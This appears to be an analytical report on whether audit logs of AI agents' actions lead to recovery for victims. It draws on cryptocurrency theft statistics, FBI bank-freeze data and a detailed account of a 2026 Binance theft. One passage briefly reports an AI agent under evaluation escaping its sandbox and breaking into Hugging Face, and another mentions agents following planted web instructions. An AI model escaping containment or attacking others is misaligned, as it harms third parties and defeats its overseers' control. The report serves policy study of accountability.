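# Does a complete record of AI agents' actions lead to recovery and redress? The evidence from cryptocurrency theft

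## What a complete record is, and what recovery and redress mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending payments, editing files or calling other online services. An audit log is a record of an agent's actions, kept so that others can later reconstruct and check them. Many proposals for governing AI agents rely on audit logs. The hope is roughly that if a log records every action, investigators can trace any harm to its source, someone will have to answer for it, and the victim will get back what they lost.

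Public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin, Ethereum and other cryptocurrencies, offer a way to test that hope. They record every transfer, anyone can read them, and thieves have been stealing from their users for well over a decade. Tracing has led to some large recoveries, but most of the stolen value has not come back.

### Who makes the claim

Some supporters of a complete record want agents to act on blockchains because the record there is public. a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, an essay from the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that public ledgers give every transaction "a receipt that anyone can audit". Payment systems could then carry receipts showing "who did what, and who's responsible if something goes wrong". The firm invests in cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in this argument. The essay also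 calls for signed credentials that link each agent to the person or company behind it and to the limits on what it may do, so it does not rely on the ledger alone to identify anyone.

*Why Smart Contracts Are the Ultimate AI Accountability Mechanism*, from the blockchain services firm Chainscore Labs, makes a stronger version of this claim. It promises a "perfect forensic trail" of agents' decisions, but concedes that such a trail can prove what an agent did without explaining why, and that victims may have no legal recourse.

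Researchers tend to ask for less. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) argues that there is often no durable record of who initiated an agent's action and under what constraints, and proposes anchoring agents' identities and behaviour in decentralised ledgers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security and privacy for AI agents on blockchains, calls for comprehensive audit trails because blockchain transactions are irreversible. That is a good reason to want a log, but a log does not make the transactions reversible. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) designs a system that puts cryptographic fingerprints of selected agent messages, approvals and tool calls on a blockchain while keeping their contents private, and states that the approach does not "prevent agent misbehavior or prove semantic truth".

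*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the case most carefully, arguing that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This makes a good record necessary for accountability, which is much easier to defend than the idea that a record is enough. But a rule that requires only logs depends on a record being enough, whether or not its drafters would defend that idea. Blockchains always have a record, so evidence from them can't settle whether accountability needs one, but it can show how much a record helps people when the other conditions are missing.

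### How a public ledger works

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, describes blockchains as tamper-evident and tamper-resistant ledgers that usually have no central authority. Many computers hold copies of the ledger. They collect new transactions into blocks, and each block contains a short fingerprint, or hash, computed from the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint of its block changes and no longer matches the one in the next block, so anyone with a copy can see the alteration. NIST (2026), background reading for a workshop, adds the condition "under ideal operation". A party that controls enough of a network can sometimes rewrite its most recent blocks.

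Tamper-evidence lets people detect later changes to an entry, but it doesn't ensure that the entry was true or complete when someone wrote it.

An address is an account number on the ledger. Whoever holds the matching secret key, a very long number, can sign transfers out of that address. Addresses have no names attached, and anyone can create as many as they like. Before the network accepts a transfer, it checks that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough funds. It does not check whether the signer obtained the key honestly. A thief with a stolen key can therefore make a valid transaction, and nothing in the ledger entry marks it as a theft.

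After a while the transaction becomes final, meaning that the network will not reverse it. On Bitcoin this happens by degrees, as each later block makes a reversal less likely. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken payment, but on a public ledger the usual way to get the money back is a second transfer, which only the holder of the key to the receiving address can sign.

There are exceptions. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that holds and moves assets, and its code can give somebody special powers. Stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar, usually work this way. Tether and Circle, the companies that issue the largest ones, can block an address from moving their tokens. Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, "have no issuer to call", as Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) puts it. After thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29,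 2026, Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion in 40 minutes. About $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin stayed under the thieves' control, although those currencies' ledgers are just as complete and public.

An exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. It commonly holds the secret keys for them. Many exchanges also check customers' identities, so they are among the few places where an address can be linked to a name. Exchanges keep some of their funds in hot wallets, whose keys are stored on internet-connected systems so that withdrawals are quick, but this also makes theft easier. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, often by locking tokens on the first and issuing equivalents on the second.

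Each ledger is a complete record only of the transfers made on it. An exchange usually records trades between its customers only in its own database, and when value crosses a bridge, an investigator has to match an entry on one ledger with an entry on another.

### What changes when an agent acts

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions, such as phone calls and online purchases, in open-ended environments. A payment is then only the last in a longer series of steps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) counts any discrete step as an agent action, whether a tool call, an approval, a delegation request or a change to a file or database. It locates harm in the whole sequence of steps, including what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which human it consulted. Authority to act often passes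 along a delegation chain, from a user through one or more agents to tools and outside services.

If such an agent pays from an address on a public ledger, the ledger records the payment but very little of that sequence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the information a market needs once agents can pay: who authorised the action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent selected, and whether the service arrived. The transfer identifies the counterparty only as an address, and the rest has to come from other records.

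The agent itself also cannot pay for the damage. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that existing US law does not let anyone hold an agent legally responsible, and in Gong's model the legal principal remains a person or an institution. An investigation that identifies only the agent still has to find that person or institution.

### Recovery, redress and accountability

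*How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a Binance spokesperson who, after the October theft, spoke of working with others to "trace, freeze and recover additional funds". Tracing, freezing and recovering funds are three different achievements, but news reports often don't distinguish between them.

Tracing means following assets or effects from one recorded event to the next. On a blockchain, it ends at an address. Attribution means establishing which person, organisation, agent or component is responsible for a recorded action, and it nearly always needs information from outside the ledger, such as an exchange's customer file. An investigator may trace stolen coins to an address and watch them sit there for years without learning who holds the key.

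A freeze stops thieves from moving stolen assets but does not return those assets to the victims. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) reports the combined total frozen by the exchange's partners one day after the theft. The figure does not measure how much had been recovered.

Recovery is the return of the lost assets or the restoration of the earlier state, as when an engineer restores a deleted database from a backup. Redress is wider and covers any remedy for the victim, including compensation from someone other than the wrongdoer. If a thief steals customers' coins from an exchange and the exchange replaces them from its own reserves, the customers have full redress, but the thief still has the coins and the exchange's owners bear the loss. Police may instead seize the coins and hold them through a long court dispute over who should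 get them. The thief no longer has the coins, but the victims have neither recovery nor redress until the court releases them.

Nian and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Their audit verdict has five parts: the action, its context, a finding of compliance or violation, the responsible component or chain, and a guarantee that the evidence is intact. It does not include payment to the victim. In ordinary speech, accountability also implies consequences, such as a penalty or a bill. Even then, the victim may get no redress, as when a court convicts a thief who has already spent the money. Redress can also come without accountability, for example when an insurer pays out on an unsolved theft.

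### From record to remedy

For a theft or an agent's harmful action to end with the victim's loss undone, a number of things have to happen, typically in something like this order:

1. **Detect.** Someone notices that an entry in the record is a theft or a mistake.
2. **Trace.** Investigators follow the assets or effects to where they are now.
3. **Stop.** Someone with the power to do so freezes the assets, or halts the agent.
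4. **Name.** Investigators establish which person or organisation is responsible, or holds the assets.
5. **Enforce.** A court, regulator or platform compels that party to give the assets up or pay. How far this power extends is called enforcement reach.
6. **Return.** The assets, or their value, get to the victim.

A little arithmetic shows why a good record can coexist with poor results. Take detection for granted and suppose that each of the five later steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that all of them succeed is

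0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

So about two victims in three get nothing back through this route, although no single step looks bad. If a perfect record made tracing certain but didn't change the other four steps, the product would rise to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and 59% of cases would still fail. One weak step also limits the total. If enforcement works in only a tenth of the cases that reach it, the chain can't succeed more than a tenth of the time, however good the log.

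The 80% is invented, and the model is crude in ways that could make its result too high or too low. A good record may help with more than tracing, for instance as evidence in court, although it gives the court no power over a defendant in a country that won't cooperate. The steps also tend to succeed or fail together, since a thief who is careless about hiding the trail is probably careless about hiding their identity. Multiplying separately measured success rates for each step would therefore tend to give too low a number. Many outcomes are also partial, with only some of the money returned.

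The order isn't fixed either. Tether and Circle can freeze tokens once they have an address, even if they don't know whose it is. Similarly, in 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation, and that the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. Redress can skip most of the list, because an insurer or an exchange can pay without waiting for anyone to trace the money or name the thief.

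### Why blockchains are a strong test, and an imperfect one

A public ledger is about as good as a record of transfers gets, because it includes every transfer, no single party can secretly edit it, and victims can read it without permission. Losses come in units with a market price, so the amounts lost and recovered are fairly easy to measure. An agent's audit log will usually be worse on most of these counts, since it may sit on the servers of the company whose agent did the damage. If a complete public record does not by itself lead to redress for theft, there is little reason to expect a private, less complete one to do so for harm done by agents.

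The inference is weaker about how often victims of agents will get redress, because cryptocurrency theft is adversarial. The thief plans for the ledger being public and will often be beyond the reach of the victim's courts. Chocron and colleagues separate this kind of intentional harm from unintentional harm, where the operator had a legitimate purpose but the agent misread its goal, had faulty settings or followed instructions planted on a web page. One of their examples is a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. Its operator may well be an ordinary business with a bank account and an insurer, and once the victim has identified that business, enforcement could be far easier than against a hacking group.

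A victim may not know who is responsible. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was behind it, even though OpenAI was not using the agent to attack anyone. The chance of recovery also depends on the kind of harm. A company can often restore a deleted file from a backup, while most theft victims have a poorer chance of getting back what they lost. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record, so redress for that victim has to take a form other than recovery.

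One incident involved both an AI agent and a cryptocurrency loss. On February 20, 2026, according to ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave a wallet to Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent he had built. Two days later, the agent's account posted that the agent had tried to send four dollars to a stranger on the social network X but had instead sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a token based on a joke. The post put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars; the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, puts it at $441,000. There was no hacker, the operator was known from the start, and the transfer was on a public ledger. But the transfer was irreversible, so recovery depended on the stranger returning the tokens.

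## How much stolen cryptocurrency comes back

Published estimates of the share of stolen cryptocurrency that is returned to its owners range from under 5% to 77%. Most recent estimates fall between about 5% and 16%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what firms count as recovered.

Global Ledger, a company that sells blockchain tracing software, publishes a fairly detailed series on crypto hacks. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) counts 224 publicly disclosed hacks in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $1.32 billion. Victims got something back in 16 of them (7.1%), and recovered 10.86% of the total value lost, or roughly $143 million. In the first half of 2025, victims got something back in 5 of 119 hacks and recovered 4.6% of the value.

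Sypalo and Syrotin take this as a sign that the balance is shifting towards defenders. They point out that the average time between a hack and its public disclosure fell from 37 hours to 18, though they accept that the data can't show that faster disclosure caused the improvement.

The firm's annual figures suggest that the improvement came earlier. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) puts losses for the whole of 2025 at $4.04 billion and returns at $263 million, or 6.5%. Of that, $139 million came back in the first half and $124 million in the second. If $139 million was 4.6% of the first half's losses, those losses were about $3.02 billion, which leaves about $1.02 billion for the second half. The return rate for the second half of 2025 was then

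$124 million ÷ $1.02 billion ≈ 12%,

slightly higher than the rate for early 2026.

The recovery rate for early 2025 was low largely because of one theft. Hackers linked to North Korea took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, and only about $38 million of it came back. Without Bybit, the rate for that half-year rises from 4.6% to 6.4%. Faster disclosure may have contributed to the remaining rise, from 6.4% to 12%. But recoveries are so few that a couple of large ones can move the rate by several percentage points. Recoveries from thefts at two cryptocurrency projects, UPCX and Balancer, made up almost half of everything returned in 2025.

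Global Ledger also found that about $1.97 billion of the remaining money, or 49% of the year's losses, had never moved or had stopped moving. Some of it was probably partway through laundering.

### Other counts

CertiK, which sells security audits, found almost the same losses for the first half of 2026. Its *Hack3D* counts $1.316 billion across 344 incidents, with $115 million, or 8.8%, "frozen and returned". This is less than Global Ledger's $143 million, although CertiK's category sounds wider. Sypalo and Syrotin's discussion of recoveries includes $71 million that remained frozen after a theft from the project Kelp DAO. If the $143 million includes that money, victims got back only about 5.5% of the losses, and the two firms' categories are more alike than they sound.

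*2025 Marks Worst Year on Record for Crypto Theft* (Bashir, 2026) reports that the security firm PeckShield counted $334.9 million "recovered or frozen" in 2025 out of $4.04 billion in losses, or 8.3%. In 2024 it was $488.5 million out of $3.01 billion, or 16%. Global Ledger's frozen and returned amounts for 2025 add up to $648 million, nearly twice PeckShield's figure. The two firms' loss totals for 2025 match only by coincidence, because PeckShield's includes $1.37 billion of scams while Global Ledger's covers what it classes as hacks.

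Most of these numbers come from companies that sell tracing or security services, and there is little independent work to check them against. These companies benefit when reported losses are large, and tracing firms also benefit from evidence that tracing and a quick response work. The numbers may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to look at the definitions before the trend.

### Why the rates differ so much

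Global Ledger's figures for 2025 are detailed enough to show how much the definitions matter. The first two rows of the table cover the same incidents.

| What the rate covers | Recovered | Losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned assets only | $263 million | $4.04 billion | 6.5% |
| Returned or frozen | $648 million | $4.04 billion | 16.0% |
| Returned or frozen, without the Nobitex coins | $564 million | $4.04 billion | 14.0% |
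| Returned only, leaving out Bybit | $225 million | $2.58 billion | 8.7% |
| Returned or frozen, leaving out Bybit | $537 million | $2.58 billion | 20.8% |

The sums assume that no asset appears under both headings. Global Ledger's frozen funds include $84 million in coins that hackers took from Nobitex, an Iranian exchange, and sent to burn addresses. Nobody holds a key to those addresses, so the coins cannot be moved or recovered.

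A writer could truthfully report that victims recovered one dollar in fifteen or that the industry "recovered or froze" one in five, depending on which of these rows they chose, even though the facts of each theft are the same.

Including or excluding scams can change the recovery rate even more. For the second quarter of 2024, the security firm Hacken published a rate of 77%. For the same quarter, CertiK's *Hack3D Q2+H1 Report* lists $99 million returned, across seven incidents, out of about $688 million lost, or 14%. Phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into handing over assets or access, made up $434 million of those losses. Even if none of the returned money came from phishing cases, excluding phishing would raise the rate only to 39%. For $99 million to be 77% of losses, the total would have to be about $129 million. Hacken's figure therefore requires a much smaller set of losses,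 a much broader definition of "recovered", or some of each.

Some studies subtract returned funds before reporting losses. *Flash Crash for Cash*, a 2021 academic survey of attacks on decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts), does this in its table of losses, which leaves out any funds that the attacker returned. This makes sense as a measure of net damage, but a fully repaid theft then appears as a loss of zero, and a reader can't work out a recovery rate from the table.

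"Recovery" can also refer to a rebound in a token's market price. The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* (2026) covers a report by Immunefi, a security platform, which found that 84% of hacked projects' tokens failed to recover in price within six months. That figure does not measure whether anyone got stolen assets back.

Immunefi counted 191 hacks in 2024 and 2025, with total losses of $4.67 billion. The five largest made up 62% of that. The average hack cost about $24.5 million, but the median was only $2.2 million. Any recovery rate weighted by value therefore depends mostly on a handful of huge thefts. For a typical victim, the share of incidents with any recovery is probably a better guide. Global Ledger put that share at 7.1% in the first half of 2026.

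The Binance theft will probably determine the "recovered or frozen" rate for the second half of 2026. A notice on the page of Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* puts third-quarter losses at $1.18 billion across 107 incidents. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports PeckShield's loss figures of $6.48 billion for October and $269 million for November. These total about $7.9 billion, of which the Binance theft is roughly 80%. A day after the theft, Binance's partners had frozen about $3 billion, which alone would produce a rate of about 38%.

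### Freezes, bounties and seizures

When stolen assets are recovered, it is usually because somebody freezes them and later releases them to the victim, the thief returns them after a negotiation, or police seize them. The published totals don't break recoveries down this way, so the evidence on each comes largely from individual cases.

To freeze stolen assets, an exchange or stablecoin issuer needs to know which address holds them while they are still there. According to Global Ledger, thieves in 2025 first moved the money about 17 hours after the hack on average, and within two seconds in the fastest case. In 76% of hacks, they moved funds before anyone had publicly disclosed the theft. Three cases made up more than four-fifths of the $385 million frozen that year, and all but $6 million was frozen in the first half.

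Negotiated returns need much less tracing. The ledger entry for the theft shows the first address that received the stolen assets, and on Ethereum a sender can attach text to a transaction. A victim can therefore write to the thief without knowing who the thief is.

The usual offer is a "bounty", in which the thief keeps about 10% and returns the rest. Sypalo and Syrotin report that attackers accepted roughly these terms from three projects in the first half of 2026: Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance. Some older cases were much larger. In 2021 an attacker took about $600 million from the bridge Poly Network and gave nearly all of it back within weeks. In 2023 the lending service Euler negotiated the return of most of the nearly $200 million an attacker had taken.

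In *Talking Transactions* (2025), Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied messages on Ethereum from its launch to February 2024 and used a language model to sort requests for the return of stolen funds by the approach they took. Attackers replied to 19.6% of the messages that proposed a compromise (95 of 485) and 15.9% of those that offered a reward (39 of 245), compared with 7.3% of pleas and 5.3% of threats.

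Xiong and colleagues treat a reply as a sign that the approach worked, but a reply doesn't mean the stolen funds were returned, and some replies may have been refusals or jokes. Victims who can offer a reward probably also differ in other ways from those who can only plead. For example, a company that has lost millions may get an answer for reasons that have little to do with how it worded its message.

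Even so, money might work better than threats. A thief who accepts a 10% bounty gives up the other 90%. One who expects to launder even 20% safely would make more by refusing, unless fear of arrest makes up the difference. Tracing can make stolen coins harder to sell, which lowers the value of keeping them, and a long trail gives investigators more chances to identify the thief. Tracing may therefore help bring about a negotiated return even when it doesn't lead anyone to the thief.

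An attacker who stole $3.8 million from Near Intents, a service for swapping tokens between blockchains, may have returned it for fear of being identified. According to White's *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*, a day after the theft the company posted addresses for returning the money, with the message "We have identified you, sir." The attacker returned everything the next day, and Near Intents said it was stopping its investigation. The company may have known who the attacker was, but a convincing bluff might have worked just as well.

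A bounty offer can also come too late. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes how the thief immediately swapped the stolen tokens for ether, which no issuer can freeze, and then sent the money through Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools many users' deposits so that outsiders can't readily match them to withdrawals. By the time Chainflip offered a 10% bounty and threatened to involve law enforcement, the thief had already done much of the laundering that a bounty would have made unnecessary.

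Bounties also have a drawback, because the thief keeps a tenth of the money and often gets a promise that the victim won't pursue the matter. Loopscale, another of Global Ledger's 2025 cases, got everything back after promising the attacker it would take no legal action if the funds arrived by a deadline. If thieves come to expect such terms, they may be more willing to hack, knowing they can keep at least a tenth of what they steal.

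State-backed hackers have less to fear from arrest, so they have little reason to negotiate. Global Ledger attributes 47% of the value stolen in 2025 to North Korean hackers. Their share was 45% in the first half of 2026, and it came from only four thefts. Negotiation is probably not realistic for nearly half of the stolen money.

Police seizures depend most heavily on tracing, and annual figures capture them poorly because they can take years. Hackers stole almost 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. In 2022, US authorities seized about 94,000 of them after following the coins across the ledger. The share recovered also depends on whether it is measured in bitcoin or dollars. The seizure covered almost four-fifths of the stolen bitcoin, but the price had risen so much that the seized coins were worth around fifty times what the whole haul had been worth on the day of the hack.

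For the same reason, the 6.5% return rate for 2025 could still rise substantially, especially since half of the money is unspent. How much it rises will depend on whether anyone can reach the people who hold the keys.

### Comparison with bank transfers

Records of bank transfers are much less public than those of cryptocurrency transfers. A victim can't look up where the money went after it reached the other bank. But the receiving bank can freeze the money if it learns of the fraud in time.

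The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has run a Recovery Asset Team for this purpose since 2018. The victim asks their bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint with the FBI. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved to another US bank and the team learns which one, it can ask that bank for a freeze too. For transfers abroad, the team works through the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and FBI offices in other countries.

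The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says that fraudsters tried to take $1.16 billion in 3,900 incidents in 2025, and that banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives 61% for transfers within the United States, and subtracting those cases from the total leaves about 52% for international ones. The FBI calls the 61% a "Recovery Rate", though it is the share of money frozen. Cryptocurrency firms also blur freezing and recovery.

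The 58% is therefore most fairly compared with Global Ledger's rate for returned or frozen assets in 2025, which was 16%. That gap overstates the advantage of banks, because the FBI's figure covers only the cases its team took up. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*, and the frozen $679 million is about 3% of that. But the 3% understates how well banks do, since many of those losses never went through a bank transfer that anyone could have recalled.

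Business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment, is a closer match. The FBI puts 2025 losses from it at $3 billion. If all the money the team froze had come from this crime, the team would have frozen about 23% of losses. The true share must be lower because the team also handles other frauds. But banks recall some transfers without the FBI's help, and the FBI's figures don't include those recoveries.

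The thefts differ too. The average case in the FBI's process involved about $300,000, against $3.8 million for the average incident in CertiK's count for early 2026, and a state hacking group plans how to move stolen money more carefully than most email fraudsters do. Bank transfers and public ledger transactions also differ in both visibility and reversibility, so the figures can't isolate the effect of either. But they show that authorities can stop a lot of money without a public record if the victim reports quickly and the money is still at an institution that will cooperate with them.

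Bank records can also fail to identify the thief, even when they correctly name the account's owner. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI's team got the account frozen, then learned that its owner was the victim of another scam, whose perpetrators wanted $1 million sent on to Hong Kong. The freeze still helped a month later, when a city government in Oregon wired $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

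In August 2025, home buyers sent $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. The buyers reported it to their bank. They and their real attorneys already knew where the money had gone, but the attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank without success. After the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the receiving bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

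## One theft followed from start to finish: Binance, October 2026

The theft from Binance on October 29, 2026 is the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, about four times the size of the Bybit theft. It also works well as a natural experiment because one thief took many kinds of asset from one exchange in a single evening, and the assets differed mainly in whether anyone could stop their transfer. Public ledgers recorded every transfer.

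### The first four hours

EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026) summarises Binance's preliminary explanation. The attackers got into an internal service that signs transfers, then sent money out in validly signed transfers that bypassed the exchange's usual withdrawal process. Binance also said that a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and its internal AI tools had helped the attackers reach its wallet engineers' devices.

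Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), by the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, reports withdrawals on ten blockchains. Novaknown, using TRM's times, reports that Tether froze 971.1 million of its USDT tokens in the thief's main receiving address at 21:01, 37 minutes after the main sweep, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later.

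Smaller issuers took longer. Ripple, the company associated with the currency XRP, froze 40.5 million of its dollar token RLUSD at 22:01. World Liberty Financial, which has links to President Trump's family, froze 27.8 million of its USD1 tokens at 22:10. At 00:08 the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to move about $30 million out of the attacker's wallet. By 00:30 TRM's count of frozen assets had reached $2.7 billion, of which about $1.77 billion was USDT.

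The attacker expected the freezes. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by Chainalysis, another tracing firm, reports that the attacker moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet used only to swap them for an asset no issuer could block. In nearly 20 minutes, the attacker swapped $325 million of them for $285 million of ether, a loss of about 12%. Ten minutes later, the attacker scattered the remaining $175 million across other wallets, where the freezes caught it.

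Professional trading firms took the other side of those swaps. They received stolen tokens minutes after the theft, when the transfers were already on the public ledger. TRM argues that the firms could have recognised the tokens by screening addresses in real time. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack*, from the newsletter crypto research regulation lab (2026), points out that it is unclear whether they had a legal duty to do so.

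The attacker had also used a signed authorisation to make one of Binance's Ethereum hot wallets run the attacker's own code. That authorisation stayed active, so the attacker was able to take new deposits six more times, the last at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the theft began. Anyone could see these transfers on the ledger as they happened, but cancelling the authorisation required Binance's keys.

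### Who could stop what

The table uses the first night's figures, mostly from TRM's count. Delays run from the main sweep at about 20:24 UTC.

| Asset | Amount taken | Who could stop it | Delay | Amount stopped | Amount not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | $2.2–2.5 billion | Tether | 37 minutes | $1.77 billion | $325 million sold, $60 million pledged for a loan, $300 million in a lending platform |
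| USDC | About $825 million | Circle | 40 minutes | About $825 million | Almost none |
| RLUSD | About $88 million | Ripple | 97 minutes | $40.5 million | $48 million sold |
| USD1 | At least $28 million | World Liberty Financial | 106 minutes | $28 million | Not reported |
| Ether and ARB tokens on Arbitrum | At least $30 million | Arbitrum's Security Council | 3 hours 44 minutes | $30 million | Not reported |
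| Other ether | Up to about $650 million | Nobody | – | None | Over 420,000 ETH, about $1 billion |
| Bitcoin | 18,270 BTC, about $1.4 billion | Nobody | – | None | All |
| XRP | 233 million XRP, about $296 million | Nobody | – | None | All |
| SOL | 970,500 SOL, about $90 million | Nobody | – | None | All |

The amounts of USDT and ether taken are estimates. The USDT figure is the sum of what Tether froze and what the thief sold, pledged or deposited elsewhere. It is a range because the thief may have bought some of the $300 million on the lending platform with other stolen tokens. EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) reports that kind of swap on Tron, the blockchain where the platform runs. The thief ended up with more ether than they took because they bought about 122,300 ETH with stolen USDT and borrowed another 19,760 ETH against it. Subtracting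 those leaves at most about 278,000 ETH taken directly from Binance.

Issuers stopped roughly four-fifths of the stolen stablecoins. By the same count, nobody had stopped any of the stolen bitcoin, XRP or SOL, or any ether outside Arbitrum. All of these assets were equally visible, so visibility can't explain the difference.

Ripple could freeze RLUSD but could do nothing about XRP. The attacker took the XRP in the first four minutes and then left it in a single address, where anyone could look at it. Whether an asset could be seized also depended on the network it was on. A committee could seize ether on Arbitrum, but no one could seize it on Ethereum itself.

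Issuers that could freeze the stolen coins also had to act quickly. Circle froze almost all of the stolen USDC within 40 minutes. Ripple took 97 minutes, by which time the thief had sold more than half of the RLUSD. Tether quickly froze the largest balance, but the thief had already swapped $325 million. Tether can block the lending platform's address to freeze the USDT there, but that would probably lock up other users' money too.

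The public record still helped, because issuers could see within minutes which addresses to block. But it only helped with assets that someone could freeze.

The Bybit theft fits the same pattern. Novaknown calculates that companies froze about 42 cents of every dollar stolen from Binance, but only about 3 cents of every dollar stolen from Bybit. The FBI blamed the same hackers for the Bybit theft, and almost all the money stolen there was ether. Novaknown attributes the difference to the mix of assets rather than a better response. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one within the Binance theft because issuers had 20 more months to practise before the Binance theft.

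### How the totals fit together

Binance values the stolen assets at $6.34 billion and TRM at $6.36 billion. The tracing firm Elliptic's figure is $6.43 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). These estimates differ by less than 2%, which price changes alone could explain. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) notes that TRM's total fell from $6.36 billion to $6.23 billion when the firm used prices at the time of its report instead of at the time of each transfer.

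The uncertainty was much greater on the first night. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, put the theft at up to $5.5 billion but doubted whether about $1.4 billion of bitcoin belonged to the attacker. The tracking firm Arkham had attributed that bitcoin to the theft, but White thought Arkham might be counting some of Binance's own funds as stolen. TRM's count included a similar amount of bitcoin. Investigators could see every transfer on the ledger, but they still had to work out which ones were thefts.

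Subtracting the $2.7 billion frozen and the $2.4 billion held in ether and bitcoin from TRM's total leaves

$6.36 billion − $2.7 billion − $2.4 billion = $1.26 billion.

About $735 million of this remainder is the XRP, the SOL, the USDT on the lending platform and the RLUSD that the thief sold, which leaves around $525 million. The thief lost about $119 million of that by trading at bad prices, according to an analysis by the data firm Bitquery that Novaknown cites. Most of the lost money went to arbitrage traders and to the people who run and supply the trading networks. The rest of the $525 million was probably in many less widely traded tokens, and falling prices may account for a little of it. If the thief sold the RLUSD for ether, the $2.4 billion already includes the proceeds, and the unexplained part is slightly larger.

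The figures for frozen assets also vary, partly because they come from different times. Binance reported $2.54 billion at 23:35 UTC on the night of the theft, about $3 billion the next day, and $2.85 billion on November 3. On December 1, its barrister told a court that about $2.86 billion in assets had been "frozen or recovered". About 89% of that December total was therefore already frozen three and a half hours after the theft began.

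### Tracing after the first night

Investigators kept tracing the stolen money long after the amount frozen had levelled off. By early November Elliptic had identified about 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions, and had found no evidence that AI agents were deciding where to send the money. By November 19 Binance's list of addresses holding stolen assets had grown to 26,000. The wallet and address counts come from different organisations, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of growth. Between November 3 and December 1, the amount frozen rose by only about $10 million. The longer list may have helped in other ways, such as by making the remaining coins harder to sell.

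TRM attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, "with high confidence". Chainalysis reached the same conclusion after tracing the stolen money to a point where it mixed with money stolen earlier from the exchange Bitget. The FBI also blamed North Korea. North Korea's mission to the UN denied involvement, and Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, rejected the FBI's finding.

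Both tracing firms named the group within about a day, which is fast for cryptocurrency theft. But they didn't name any individuals, and the group works for a government that won't hand anyone over.

Basis Desk's *Elliptic Flags First Bitcoin Mixing from Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the thieves had begun sending bitcoin through mixing services by November 2. Elliptic's figures from about three weeks later, given in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), show that the thieves had sent $149 million of bitcoin into coinjoins, joint transactions that make it harder to tell whose coins are whose. They also show that another $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, down from $3.24 billion on November 2.

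The falling market, rather than laundering, could account for more than half of that $890 million decline if Elliptic valued the wallets at current prices. Bitcoin dropped from about $77,800 to $63,800 between November 2 and 19, and ether fell by about a fifth. But Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, quotes the US Justice Department as saying on November 12 that the hackers continued to launder money through bridges, mixers and exchanges.

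### From frozen tokens to court orders

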